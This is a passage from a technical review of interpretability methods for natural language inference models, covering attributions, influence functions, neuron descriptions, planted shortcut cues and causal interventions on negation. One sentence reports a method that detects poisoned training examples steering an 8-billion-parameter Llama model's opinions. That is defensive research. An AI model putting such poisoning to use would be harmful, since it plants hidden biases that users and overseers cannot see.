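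They judged the explanations on four properties: faithfulness, agreement with people, how much the explanations help a second model predict the first model's answers, and complexity. A phrase pair contains more words than a single highlight, so they marked the same number of distinct words for every type of explanation.

Faithfulness was measured by how often the predicted label changed. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven cases and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs never had the best comprehensiveness, probably because phrases include words that the model doesn't need. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven cases, and single words in three. The sufficiency result is less certain, because the paper's formula gives higher scores to better explanations, but its charts are labelled "the lower the better".

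Both tests separate linked words before scoring an explanation. An explanation that links the two "not"s gets the same result as one that lists them separately, because the test masks the same two words. Sun and colleagues' faithfulness results therefore show which words each type of explanation selects, but not whether it connects them correctly.

Comparing explanations with human annotations tests the connections they make between the two sentences. The table gives average precision for BERT on SNLI, first against the phrase pairs that SpanEx's annotators linked and then against the words in those pairs.

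| Phrase pairs from | Agreement on links | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 57.4% | 78.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.4% | 76.5% |
| Shapley values | 30.2% | 75.6% |
| Random choice | 33.8% | 77.0% |

Attention is far better than the other methods at linking words and phrases across the two sentences, while Shapley values do worse than chance. Comparing only highlighted words would not show attention's advantage, because no method differs much from random choice on that measure.

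Sun and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers, using a second model in place of a person. The second model had the same architecture as the first and learned to predict the first model's answers from the sentence pairs. In the version with explanations, special symbols marked the most important words or phrases and showed their rank. On SNLI, the second BERT model reached an F1 score of 84.7 without explanations. With explanations based on integrated gradients, it reached 86.0 for single words, 85.8 for word pairs and 88.9 for phrase pairs.

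Sun and colleagues report that phrase pairs helped most in nine of the twelve cases, although their detailed results show ten. The largest gain from phrase pairs was 7.9 points, with Shapley values and BART on SNLI. Single words gave a gain of 8.3 points in the same case, the largest of all. The form of the explanation also affected the results. When they added the explanation as text at the end of the input, phrase pairs helped most in all six cases with BART but in only two of six with BERT.

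These gains show that the marks carry information about the first model's answer, but not that they describe how the model reached it. The second model also received explanations when it was tested, so it could have learned that certain patterns of marks go with certain labels. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, would help users for the same reason.

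Complexity depends on how evenly an explanation spreads its scores. It is low when a few items stand out, which should make the explanation easier to read. Explanations using single words or phrase pairs were usually about equally complex, and those using word pairs were more complex.

### Phrases as players in language models

Treating whole phrases as players also makes it feasible to compute exact Shapley interactions for language models. *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on pairs whose hypothesis contains a metaphor. For example, the premise "The faculty meeting was highly aggressive" entails "The faculty meeting was a war." The dataset has 1,500 pairs, half entailments and half contradictions.

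They tested five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and added up to three hints to the prompt. One hint was the idea behind the metaphor (conflict or violence), another was the subject it describes (discussion or negotiation), and the third was a written explanation of why the hypothesis follows from the premise or contradicts it.

To compute the interactions, they used the two smallest models and limited each sentence pair to nine phrases. With the three hints, each pair had at most 12 players and 4,096 subsets. Even so, processing a quarter of the 690 pairs they analysed took about 40 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

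In two examples that Mistral 7B labelled correctly, the separate parts of the input favoured the wrong label, but the interactions between them outweighed their individual effects. A list of single-phrase effects would have misrepresented those predictions. Sengupta and colleagues also found high scores for "a war" and for the hint about conflict, and suggest that the model may interpret metaphors somewhat as people do.

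Two examples are little evidence for that, and the written hint comes close to giving away the answer. Sengupta and colleagues state that the hint improved F1 in all settings, but their results show this only for the two smallest models. Without solved examples in the prompt, adding the explanation alone raised Mistral's score from 0.63 to 0.84 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.90 to 0.85. All three larger models did worse with the explanation, with or without solved examples.

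The interaction scores may also be quite noisy. Sengupta and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.8, at which a model can give different answers to the same input. Each interaction combines at least four answers, so a chance change in one of them can create a false link between two phrases or hide a real one.

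## Finding learned shortcuts through training examples, neurons and planted cues

Scores for words and phrases describe how a trained model treats one sentence pair, but they don't show where the model learned to answer that way. If a model answers "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears, it learned to do so from its training pairs, and particular neurons may now respond to the word. Researchers have looked for shortcuts in both training examples and neurons. They have also planted shortcuts to check whether word scores can reveal them.

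### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss, a measure of error. If the example $z_i$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$ points in the direction that raises the loss on $z_i$ fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards a better fit to $z_i$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the parameters move less, because moving would spoil the fit to the other examples. The influence of $z_i$ on a test pair $x$ is then

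$$I(z_i, x) = \nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

where $L_{\hat y}(x)$ is the loss for the label that the model predicted. Training pairs with positive scores support the prediction, and those with negative scores oppose it.

Han and colleagues computed these scores for BERT. They trained only the last four of its twelve layers and approximated $H^{-1}$. Scoring all 10,000 training pairs for one test input still took about ten minutes on a GPU.

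Han and colleagues turned to training examples because they believed that word highlights "necessarily fail" on NLI. The two "not"s with Shapley values of 0 support this view, but "necessarily" is too strong, since highlights work well for a model that relies on a single word. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, influential examples don't show how the model combined words either, so a reader has to work out what the examples have in common.

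In one of their test pairs, the manager "was encouraged by the secretary", and the model correctly predicted that the secretary encouraged the manager. One of the training pairs that most supported this prediction had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it." None of the four supporting pairs they list turns a passive sentence into an active one, but in all of them the two sentences share words. The model may therefore have reached the right answer by matching words.

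To check the influence scores, which had disagreed with the word scores on NLI, Han and colleagues removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained the model, and measured how its confidence in the original predictions changed. These are averages over five random seeds:

| Examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most opposing | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Scores near zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
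| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The supporting examples clearly mattered, but the result for opposing examples on NLI is less certain because the margin of error was 1.4 points. Each removal took out 1,000 examples, so the check is stronger evidence for the ranking as a whole than for the score of any one training pair.

### Measuring a suspected shortcut

Han and colleagues also wanted a number for how much a suspected shortcut, such as word overlap, matters to one prediction. For each training pair, they took its influence $I$ and the overlap $s$ between its two sentences, and fitted the curve

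$$s = aI^2 + bI + c.$$

If the most supporting and most opposing training pairs both have high overlap, the curve rises at both ends and $a$ is positive. If overlap is unrelated to influence, $a$ should be close to zero. The same method works for negation, with $s$ indicating whether a training pair contains a negation. The table gives average values of $a$ in thousandths.

| Test pairs | Overlap | Negation |
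|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicted entailment | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, model predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS entailments | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

On HANS, the value is almost the same whichever label the model predicts. Han and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the overlap when it predicts "non-entailment". But the near-equal values also mean that the measure can't show whether overlap determined the prediction.

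In the last row, hypotheses such as "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor." Training pairs with negation then became more influential, and overlap mattered much less. Han and colleagues describe the two cues as competing. However, when the premise is affirmative, as it is here, the "not" shortcut gives the same answer as comparing the polarities of the two sentences, and a model could have learned either from training pairs with negation.

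They warn that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. For example, the two sentences in each influential example might share many words simply because the example resembles the test pair, whose sentences also share many words.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that the method also requires someone to suspect the right shortcut in advance. They instead highlight words in the influential training examples, so that people can notice a pattern without guessing it first. They tried this on HANS pairs that a BERT model wrongly called entailments, and counted a success if the top word in a training pair occurred in both its premise and its hypothesis. Random choice succeeded 16.7% of the time. The success rate was below 40%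 when they chose training pairs by influence, but up to 80.9% when they chose the pairs whose internal representations were most like the test pair's.

The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because any highlighted word counts as a success when a training pair's two sentences contain exactly the same words. A method that retrieves such pairs because they resemble HANS would score well even if its highlights were random.

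Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to identify words planted in film reviews as false clues to sentiment. The students found 3.7% of the planted words from influential examples alone, 31.6% from word highlights in the test review, and 47.0% from highlighted training examples. Most gave up early when they had only influential examples. Sentence pairs are shorter than film reviews, but a reader given only a list of them must still work out which words matter.

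### How far to trust influence estimates

The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters. Neural networks have many good solutions, and training usually stops before it reaches one exactly. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the effects of retraining. For a tiny network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large parameters and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

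Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, interpret the mismatch more favourably. They found that it arises mostly because the estimates and retraining measure different things. Retraining shows what a new model would learn without the example, while the estimates approximate what happens when the existing model adjusts to losing the example but keeps its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models. Scores interpreted this way can help explain one particular model, but they don't show whether deleting the example and retraining would remove a shortcut.

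Retraining is also an unstable standard. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks on about 1,000 images of handwritten characters, changing only the random starting weights. On the digits, influence scores from two such networks had a correlation of 0.02. When they removed each example and retrained, the correlation was 0.04. An example that matters in one training run may therefore hardly matter in another. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) build this randomness into their estimates and report that their method reliably detects poisoned training examples that steer the opinions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

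Shortcuts are also hard to trace to single examples because a model can learn the same shortcut from many of them. A model trained without one of SNLI's contradictions with "Nobody" could still learn the shortcut from dozens of others, so each example could have a low score even though together they are responsible. Removing a tenth of the data, as Han and colleagues did, can reveal such a joint effect.

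Newer tests also remove many examples at a time, retraining a model on random subsets of its data and checking whether the influence scores predict the results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much the random seed affects such tests. For an image classifier, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance in the output as the choice of training data did. For BERT on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the ratio was 0.19. The instability in small image networks may therefore be less of a problem for BERT on sentence pairs, at least when many examples change together.

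Results on language models are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested a pattern involving negation. Words such as "anymore" normally need a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is acceptable and "I'm playing anymore" is not. They trained one GPT-2 model on 5.6 billion tokens of text and another on the same text without the sentences that show this pattern. The first model preferred the acceptable sentence in 86% of 100 test pairs and the second in 54%, so the first had learned the pattern mostly from the sentences that were removed for the second.

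A good influence method should therefore rank those sentences first. At best, about half of the ten highest-ranked sentences showed the pattern. Many of the others contained part of it, such as a negation without a word like "anymore". To get this result, Sindlinger and colleagues had to subtract each training sentence's influence on the unacceptable sentence from its influence on the acceptable one. Pairs that differ only in a "not" would allow a similar subtraction in NLI.

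The simplest of their three methods, which leaves out $H$, didn't favour the relevant sentences even on average. With such a method, the most influential examples might not show a shortcut even if the model relies on it, so Han and colleagues' "necessary" condition holds only if the influence scores are accurate.

### Describing neurons with formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for shortcuts inside a model. They trained a BiLSTM classifier on SNLI and recorded which of 10,000 validation pairs gave each neuron in its last hidden layer an activation above zero. For each neuron, they then looked for a logical formula that was true of the same pairs.

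The formulas use simple features. A feature can be one of the 2,000 most common words, or a part of speech, in either the premise or the hypothesis. It can also be the degree of word overlap between the two. If $M$ is the set of pairs that make the neuron fire and $C$ is the set for which the formula is true, the match is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|},$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical. The search works as follows:

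1. Score every single feature and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with another feature, using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Keep the ten best formulas, and repeat until they reach a set length.

These are three of the neurons they describe, with formulas of up to five features. The second column gives the main part of each formula.

| Neuron | Fires when | Label it favours | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
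| 870 | "man" is in the premise but not the hypothesis, and "woman" is not in the premise | Contradiction | 0.12 |
| 99 | word overlap is above 75%, with no adjective in the hypothesis and no "people" in the premise | Entailment | 0.12 |
| 39 | "nobody" is in the hypothesis, with no "hair", adverb or "'s" in the premise | Contradiction | 0.47 |

The descriptions resemble known shortcuts, but the first two fit loosely. A match of 0.12 means that the neuron fires and its formula is true in only about one in eight of the pairs where at least one of these holds. Calling neuron 870 a gender detector leaves most of its behaviour unexplained. Longer formulas fit better, and the scores were still rising at 30 features, but few people could understand a formula that long.

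Mu and Andreas then calculated the model's accuracy on the pairs that made each neuron fire. The better a formula of up to three features described a neuron, the less accurate the model was on those pairs, with a correlation of −0.60. In an image classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. They attribute the difference to the available features. Objects and colours are reasonable evidence for what a photograph shows, but single words and overlap between the sentences are too simple for NLI. A neuron that these simple features describe well is therefore probably tracking a shortcut, while one that compared the two sentences properly might fit no formula well and look uninterpretable.

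The correlation doesn't show that these neurons cause the errors, because many neurons fire on every pair. As a more direct test, Mu and Andreas edited sentences to trigger a chosen neuron. The premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" entails "The ladies are cooking," and the model correctly predicted entailment. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking," which makes the pair neutral, since someone elsewhere could be cooking too. The model's prediction changed to contradiction, as expected from the formula for neuron 39.

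This shows that adding "nobody but" misled the model on this pair. It is weaker evidence about neuron 39, because the edit changed the input to the whole network and other neurons may also respond to "nobody". Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. The counts of give-away words in SNLI would have suggested the same edit without a search through neurons.

### NOT in a formula and "not" in a sentence

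The three NOTs in the formula for neuron 39 are part of the researchers' description of when the neuron fires. "NOT hair" means that it tends to fire when the premise doesn't mention hair. This doesn't show that the model can work out how negation changes a sentence's meaning, since a model that ignored the word "not" completely could still have neurons whose formulas contain many NOTs.

This formula requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and no adverb in the premise. The adverb condition is especially easy to misread as a comparison of the two sentences' polarities, because the part-of-speech tags count "not" as an adverb. But it also excludes premises with ordinary adverbs such as "together" and "quickly", which are far more common in photo captions than "not".

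Formulas of this kind could describe a neuron that does compare polarities. It would fire when both sentences contain "not" or neither does:

(premise "not" AND hypothesis "not") OR (NOT premise "not" AND NOT hypothesis "not")

On SNLI, however, the premises hardly ever contain "not", so the formula would be true of nearly the same pairs as the much shorter "NOT hypothesis 'not'". The search could not distinguish a neuron that compares the two sentences from one that depends only on the hypothesis. Running the search on pairs with "not" in either sentence or both, such as those by Hossain and colleagues, would separate the two. The features would still be too crude for ScoNe, because they record that a word is present but not what it applies to.

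### Planting a cue and looking for it

All these methods share a difficulty, which is that nobody knows for certain which shortcuts the model learned. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, get around it by planting one, in these steps:

1. Add new examples to a dataset, increasing its size by 20%. Each is a real text with invented tokens inserted, and the tokens alone determine its label.
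2. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue. The first model should be right almost every time and the second should do no better than chance.
4. Compute word scores for the first model and check whether the planted tokens rank highest.

The third step confirms that the model uses the cue. In these experiments, every model trained with a cue scored at least 99.7% on the test texts, while the models trained without one scored 50%.

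They planted three kinds of cue. The simplest is a single token that gives the label. In the second, the same token indicates the label only if another particular token is also present. In the third, two tokens always occur together and their order determines the label. For both two-token cues, some ordinary training texts contained one of the tokens without the other, so neither was a reliable sign by itself.

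The table shows results for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, on short film reviews. Each figure is the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the cue, counting only the top word for the single-token cue and the top two for the others.

| Method | BERT: single, in context, ordered | LSTM: single, in context, ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
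| Gradient, average | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 |
| Input × gradient | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

A method that works on single tokens may not work on pairs. On the LSTM, input × gradient always ranked a single-token cue first, but in longer reviews it found only 35% of the cue words when the token depended on context. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient worked almost perfectly, with a lowest score of 0.87, while averaging the same gradients found fewer than half the cue words. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple word combinations in BERT.

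For NLI, the single-token result applies best to words like "nobody". If a BERT classifier relies on one such word, the L2 norm of the gradient will probably rank it near the top. The result may not fully apply, because the planted tokens were new to the model and always determined the label, whereas real give-away words are familiar and only make a label more likely.

These results are less informative about "not". All the tasks had one text and two labels, and none of the cues worked like polarity, where changing either of two words reverses the answer. A method also succeeds just by ranking both words highly. For the ordered pair, a perfect explanation highlights the same two tokens whichever label the model predicts, so it can't show why the model predicted one label rather than the other. Bastings and colleagues note that word scores don't reveal interactions or the model's logic.

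A closer test would plant one of two new tokens in each premise and one in each hypothesis, and label the pair "entailment" if the tokens match and "contradiction" if they differ. Neither token would favour a label by itself. A method that scores interactions should then find a strong link between the premise's token and the hypothesis's token, and researchers would know the link was real.

### Watching attributions during training

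Researchers usually explain a model after training it, but repeating the explanations during training could show when the model starts to rely on a shortcut. In January 2026, Dhayalkar computed word scores after each of five training epochs for two small models related to BERT. One of the two tasks, QNLI, requires comparing two texts but has no contradiction label.

Dhayalkar defines drift as one minus the rank correlation between a text's word scores in consecutive epochs, averaged over 500 texts. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch at which the average drift over two consecutive epochs is no higher than the median for the whole run. This point was epoch 3 in every experiment, with or without a planted cue.

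We learn little from that agreement, because it follows from the definition. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they fall steadily, their median is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$, which is the average that the rule checks at epoch 3. The average at epoch 2 is higher, so any run with steadily falling drift would "stabilize" at epoch 3, whatever the model had learned.

The scores for the cue itself are more useful. Dhayalkar put a token that revealed the label in front of 80% of the training texts and tracked its share of the total attribution, which peaked around epoch 3. The planted token lowered the best accuracy on clean QNLI data from 88.9% to 84.6% for one model and from 91.4% to 88.8% for the other.

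Tracking a score like this requires knowing which word to watch, and for NLI "not" would be an obvious choice. But Dhayalkar's measure ignores the sign of each score, so it could miss when a model stops treating "not" as evidence of contradiction and starts comparing the polarities of the two sentences.

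## Testing accounts of what happens inside the model

A model that compares the polarities of two sentences may store the result, agreement or disagreement, in one of its internal vectors. Researchers often look for this result by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict it from the vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

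Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A tiny network takes three numbers and computes

$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = x + y + z, \qquad h_3 = z,$$

but its output is simply $h_2$. A probe can read $x + y$ perfectly from $h_1$, which suggests that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output is 6. If a researcher replaces $h_1$ with 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the output is still 6, so the network doesn't use $h_1$. A network whose output was $h_1 + h_3$ would have given 12.

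An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's internal state with the same part of its state on another input. It can test an account of how the model combines information, because the account predicts the output after each replacement.

### Swapping vectors between sentence pairs

Geiger and colleagues had already tried this on NLI in 2020. They used a BERT model they had trained further on MoNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ in one noun, and wanted to know whether it followed a short algorithm. The algorithm finds the relation between the two nouns, reverses it if the pair contains "not", and returns the result as the label.

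Suppose the first pair is "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers," an entailment. The second is "A man is walking a pug" and "A man is walking a dog," also an entailment. The test has four steps:

1. Run BERT on the second pair and save the vector at one location, such as the third layer above "dog".
2. Run BERT on the first pair, but put the saved vector in place of the one above "flowers". The later layers then compute as usual.
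3. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same change. The broader noun came first before the swap, and now the narrower one does. Since "not" is still there, the answer should change to neutral.
4. Compare this with BERT's answer.

Neither pair is neutral by itself, so BERT couldn't get "neutral" by copying the second pair's label. But the saved vector may also encode the word "dog", and BERT could answer "neutral" because not holding plants neither implies nor rules out not holding a dog. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged help to rule this out. If the saved vector comes from "guitar" in a pair that goes from "instrument" to "guitar", the broader noun still comes first, and the algorithm still answers "entailment". A model that used only the word "guitar" from that vector would answer "neutral", because guitars are unrelated to plants.

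Before making any swaps, Geiger and colleagues trained probes at 36 locations, covering twelve layers above the opening marker and above each of the two nouns. They also trained probes on random labels to check that the probes weren't just memorising examples. The noun relation was easy to read at every location except the first two layers above the opening marker, so the probes hardly narrowed down where BERT might use the relation.

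The researchers then chose the most promising location, the third layer above the hypothesis's noun, and made about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples. They searched for subsets in which every swap between two members gave the algorithm's answer. The largest subset had 98 of the 2,678 examples, or 3.7%. Three more had 63, 47 and 37, for a total of 9.1%, although swaps between different subsets did not have to give the algorithm's answer.

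Geiger and colleagues call these subsets large and calculate that random outcomes would almost never produce one with more than 20 members. Random outcomes are a weak baseline, because even at a location with no influence, swaps between examples with the same noun relation would always agree with the algorithm. Neither the model's answer nor the algorithm's would change. The search therefore required some swaps that changed the answer. Even so, the largest subset covers only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns in MoNLI, so the vectors may contain information about particular kinds of things as well as the relation.

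The true share could be higher, because the researchers fully tested only one location and used an approximate search. BERT might also store the relation in different places for different sentences. But BERT correctly answered 90% of the held-out pairs with "not", so for most of its correct answers there is no evidence that it followed the algorithm.

### More complex sentences, and erasing a variable

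The 2021 study applied the method to artificial sentences with several quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread." A natural logic program labels these pairs by finding the relations between matching phrases and combining those relations. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the test pairs, compared with 46.3% for a BiLSTM.

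Geiger and colleagues made up to a million swaps at each location, using 1,000 examples that the model had labelled correctly. For almost every phrase relation they tested, BERT matched the program on a substantial subset of the examples, while the BiLSTM's subsets were much smaller. Probes could recover the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "stale bread" and "bread", at nearly every location, but the swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few.

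This result is less surprising given that BERT had also been trained on separate phrase pairs labelled with the relations that the researchers later looked for. Without those pairs, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The study therefore shows that BERT can learn to compare phrases and combine the results, but not that ordinary NLI training would teach it to. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training BERT directly on swaps so that it represents these relations fully.

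Another approach is to erase a variable and see whether accuracy falls. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe for a variable, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing the most common class. They then passed the altered vector to the model's final classifier.

Their test pairs resemble MoNLI's, and the correct label depends on just two things: the relation between the nouns, and whether the context keeps or reverses entailment (its monotonicity). Erasing either should therefore hurt a model that uses them. These are the results for a RoBERTa model that had an accuracy of about 80% before any erasure:

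| Erased variable | Change in probe accuracy | Change in NLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the nouns | −40.4 points | +0.1 points |
| Monotonicity | −46.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Both together | −44.0 points | +0.3 points |
| The correct label itself | −37.5 points | −1.6 points |

Rozanova and colleagues conclude from these results that the test is at fault. Taken at face value, the table would mean that the model uses neither variable, although only these two determine the label, and that it barely needs information about the label to predict it. The test removes only a few of the vector's many directions, and the rest may contain copies of the same information.

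They therefore tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the label, for both variables together or for the noun relation. Directions for monotonicity, the variable that "not" changes, did not help dramatically more than random ones. This test also needs careful comparison with random directions, because as few as three of them sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes did far worse. A follow-up, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), measured how much changes in monotonicity and the noun relation affect predictions.

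### Event matching and polarity in newer models

All these studies used models trained specifically for NLI. In November 2026, Doan and colleagues instead tested prompted language models to see whether they follow the rule $r = m\,p_1p_2$ internally. Each prompt contained one or three premises, such as "John did not visit PlaceA," and one hypothesis, such as "John visited PlaceA." The model answered T (must be true), F (must be false) or U (cannot be determined). If the models follow the rule, polarity should affect the answer only when the events match.

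Of seven open models, only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on all the initial tests. Llama 3.1 8B answered T to almost everything. To limit computation, Doan and colleagues examined only Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini in detail. Both models responded mainly to the relevant premise. When one of three premises matched the hypothesis, changing its polarity moved Qwen's preference between T and F 37 times as much as changing another premise's polarity did. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15.

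A single vector in these models can mix many variables, so replacing all of it would change too much. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which replaces only part of a vector:

$$\tilde h = h_b + BB^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

Here $h_b$ is the vector from the prompt being tested, $h_s$ is the vector from a second prompt, and the 64 columns of $B$ are directions that span a subspace. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts $B$ until the swaps produce the answers the rule predicts.

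A subspace trained this way could succeed for the wrong reason, for instance by carrying over the second prompt's answer, so Doan and colleagues designed controls to catch this. Suppose both sentences in the first prompt are affirmative and both in the second are negative, so both prompts have the answer T. Copying only the hypothesis's polarity into the first prompt should pair an affirmative premise with a negative hypothesis and change the answer to F. A subspace that carried the second prompt's answer, or the agreement between its two sentences, would leave the answer at T.

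The next table gives each variable's lowest accuracy across the controls, at the layer that worked best. The two positions are the last token of the hypothesis and the token just before the model answers.

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini: hypothesis, answer | Qwen3-8B: hypothesis, answer |
|---|---|---|
| Premise's polarity | 68.3%, 41.7% | 70.2%, 15.3% |
| Hypothesis's polarity | 77.0%, 52.4% | 88.1%, 13.3% |
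| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8%, 99.4% | 99.9%, 99.3% |
| Whether the events match | 88.4%, 68.9% | 90.7%, 62.9% |

Each polarity is much harder to isolate at the answer than at the end of the hypothesis, especially in Qwen, while the agreement between the two is equally clear at both positions. This fits a model that reads both polarities, compares them and passes on the result. Replacing the values in a learned subspace with values from random prompts also lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size.

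However, the near-perfect scores for agreement are weaker evidence than they look, because when the events match, agreeing polarities always mean the answer is T and disagreeing ones always mean it is F. A subspace that carried only the second prompt's answer would therefore pass every control used for this score. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the comparison of polarities from the decision between T and F.

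### Copying two variables at once

To test whether matching and agreement work together, Doan and colleagues started with a prompt whose events didn't match, so the correct answer was U. They copied the match from a second prompt and the polarity agreement or disagreement from a third, whose events didn't match either. The rule then predicts T or F, depending on the third prompt's polarities.

| Model | Predicted answer | Better of the two single swaps | Both swaps |
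|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | F | 0.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini | T | 12.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | F | 0.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | T | 2.8% | 98.5% |

The third prompt's own answer was U, so copying that answer can't explain the success. But another test suggests that the subspace for agreement doesn't work as the rule requires. In this test, the first prompt's events always matched, and the researchers copied only whether the second prompt's polarities agreed. These are the results at the end of the hypothesis:

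| Second prompt's events | Second prompt's polarities | What should happen | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Same relation as in the first | Answer stays | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Match | Opposite relation | Answer reverses | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Don't match | Same relation | Answer stays | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Don't match | Opposite relation | Answer reverses | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A swap from a non-matching prompt nearly always changed the answer, whether or not it should have. This may be because whenever training copied agreement from a non-matching prompt into a matching one, the two prompts had opposite relations. The subspace could therefore succeed by reversing the answer, without representing the relation.

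This also weakens the joint-swap result. Copying the match alone should make a model answer according to the first prompt's polarities. Copying it alone almost never gave the predicted answer, so the third prompt must nearly always have had the opposite relation. A subspace that reverses the answer whenever its source doesn't match could then account for much of the success. Doan and colleagues conclude only that the two subspaces interact, and say the test doesn't show a literal multiplication.

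### Other forms of negation and MNLI

The subspaces were trained only on "did not". Without further training, the subspace for agreement also worked with "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that", with at least 96.8% accuracy. The model therefore seems to reach the same internal state from different wordings, although a subspace that encoded the answer itself would also pass this test.

Doan and colleagues then used 155 sets of four MNLI pairs, which vary the position of "not" as in the museum pairs. They kept only sets whose labels follow the product of signs, so the test doesn't show how the models handle cases where that rule gives the wrong label. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the pairs right, but got all four right in only 54.8% of the sets. Phi-4 Mini got 54.8% of the pairs right, and all four right in 18.1% of the sets.

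The learned subspaces partly transferred to these sentences. Copying the opposite relation just before the answer gave the predicted answer in 83.2% of cases for Qwen and 65.3% for Phi-4 Mini. Copying it at the end of the hypothesis did so in only 25.9% of cases for Qwen and 36.9% for Phi-4 Mini. Transfer was best just before the answer, where a comparison of polarities is hardest to distinguish from the finished answer.

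Swapping the matching variable changed T or F to U in 77.9% of cases for Qwen and 88.9% for Phi-4 Mini, and changed U to T or F in about 64% and 66%, respectively. Swapping the agreement variable rarely caused either change. Even on ordinary text, the models seem to separate whether an answer is possible from which answer it is.

### Whether the model normally uses a learned subspace

A swap in a learned subspace may change the output by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues raised this broader objection in 2024 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, and Doan and colleagues cite it.

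Suppose a model computes its output from a vector of three numbers, $(a, b, c)$. Both $a$ and $c$ are +1 when the polarities agree and −1 when they disagree, and $b$ is always 0. The output is $c + 2b$, where a positive value means entailment, so the model uses $c$ but does not use $a$.

Now take the direction $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and swap it from a pair that disagrees into a pair that agrees:

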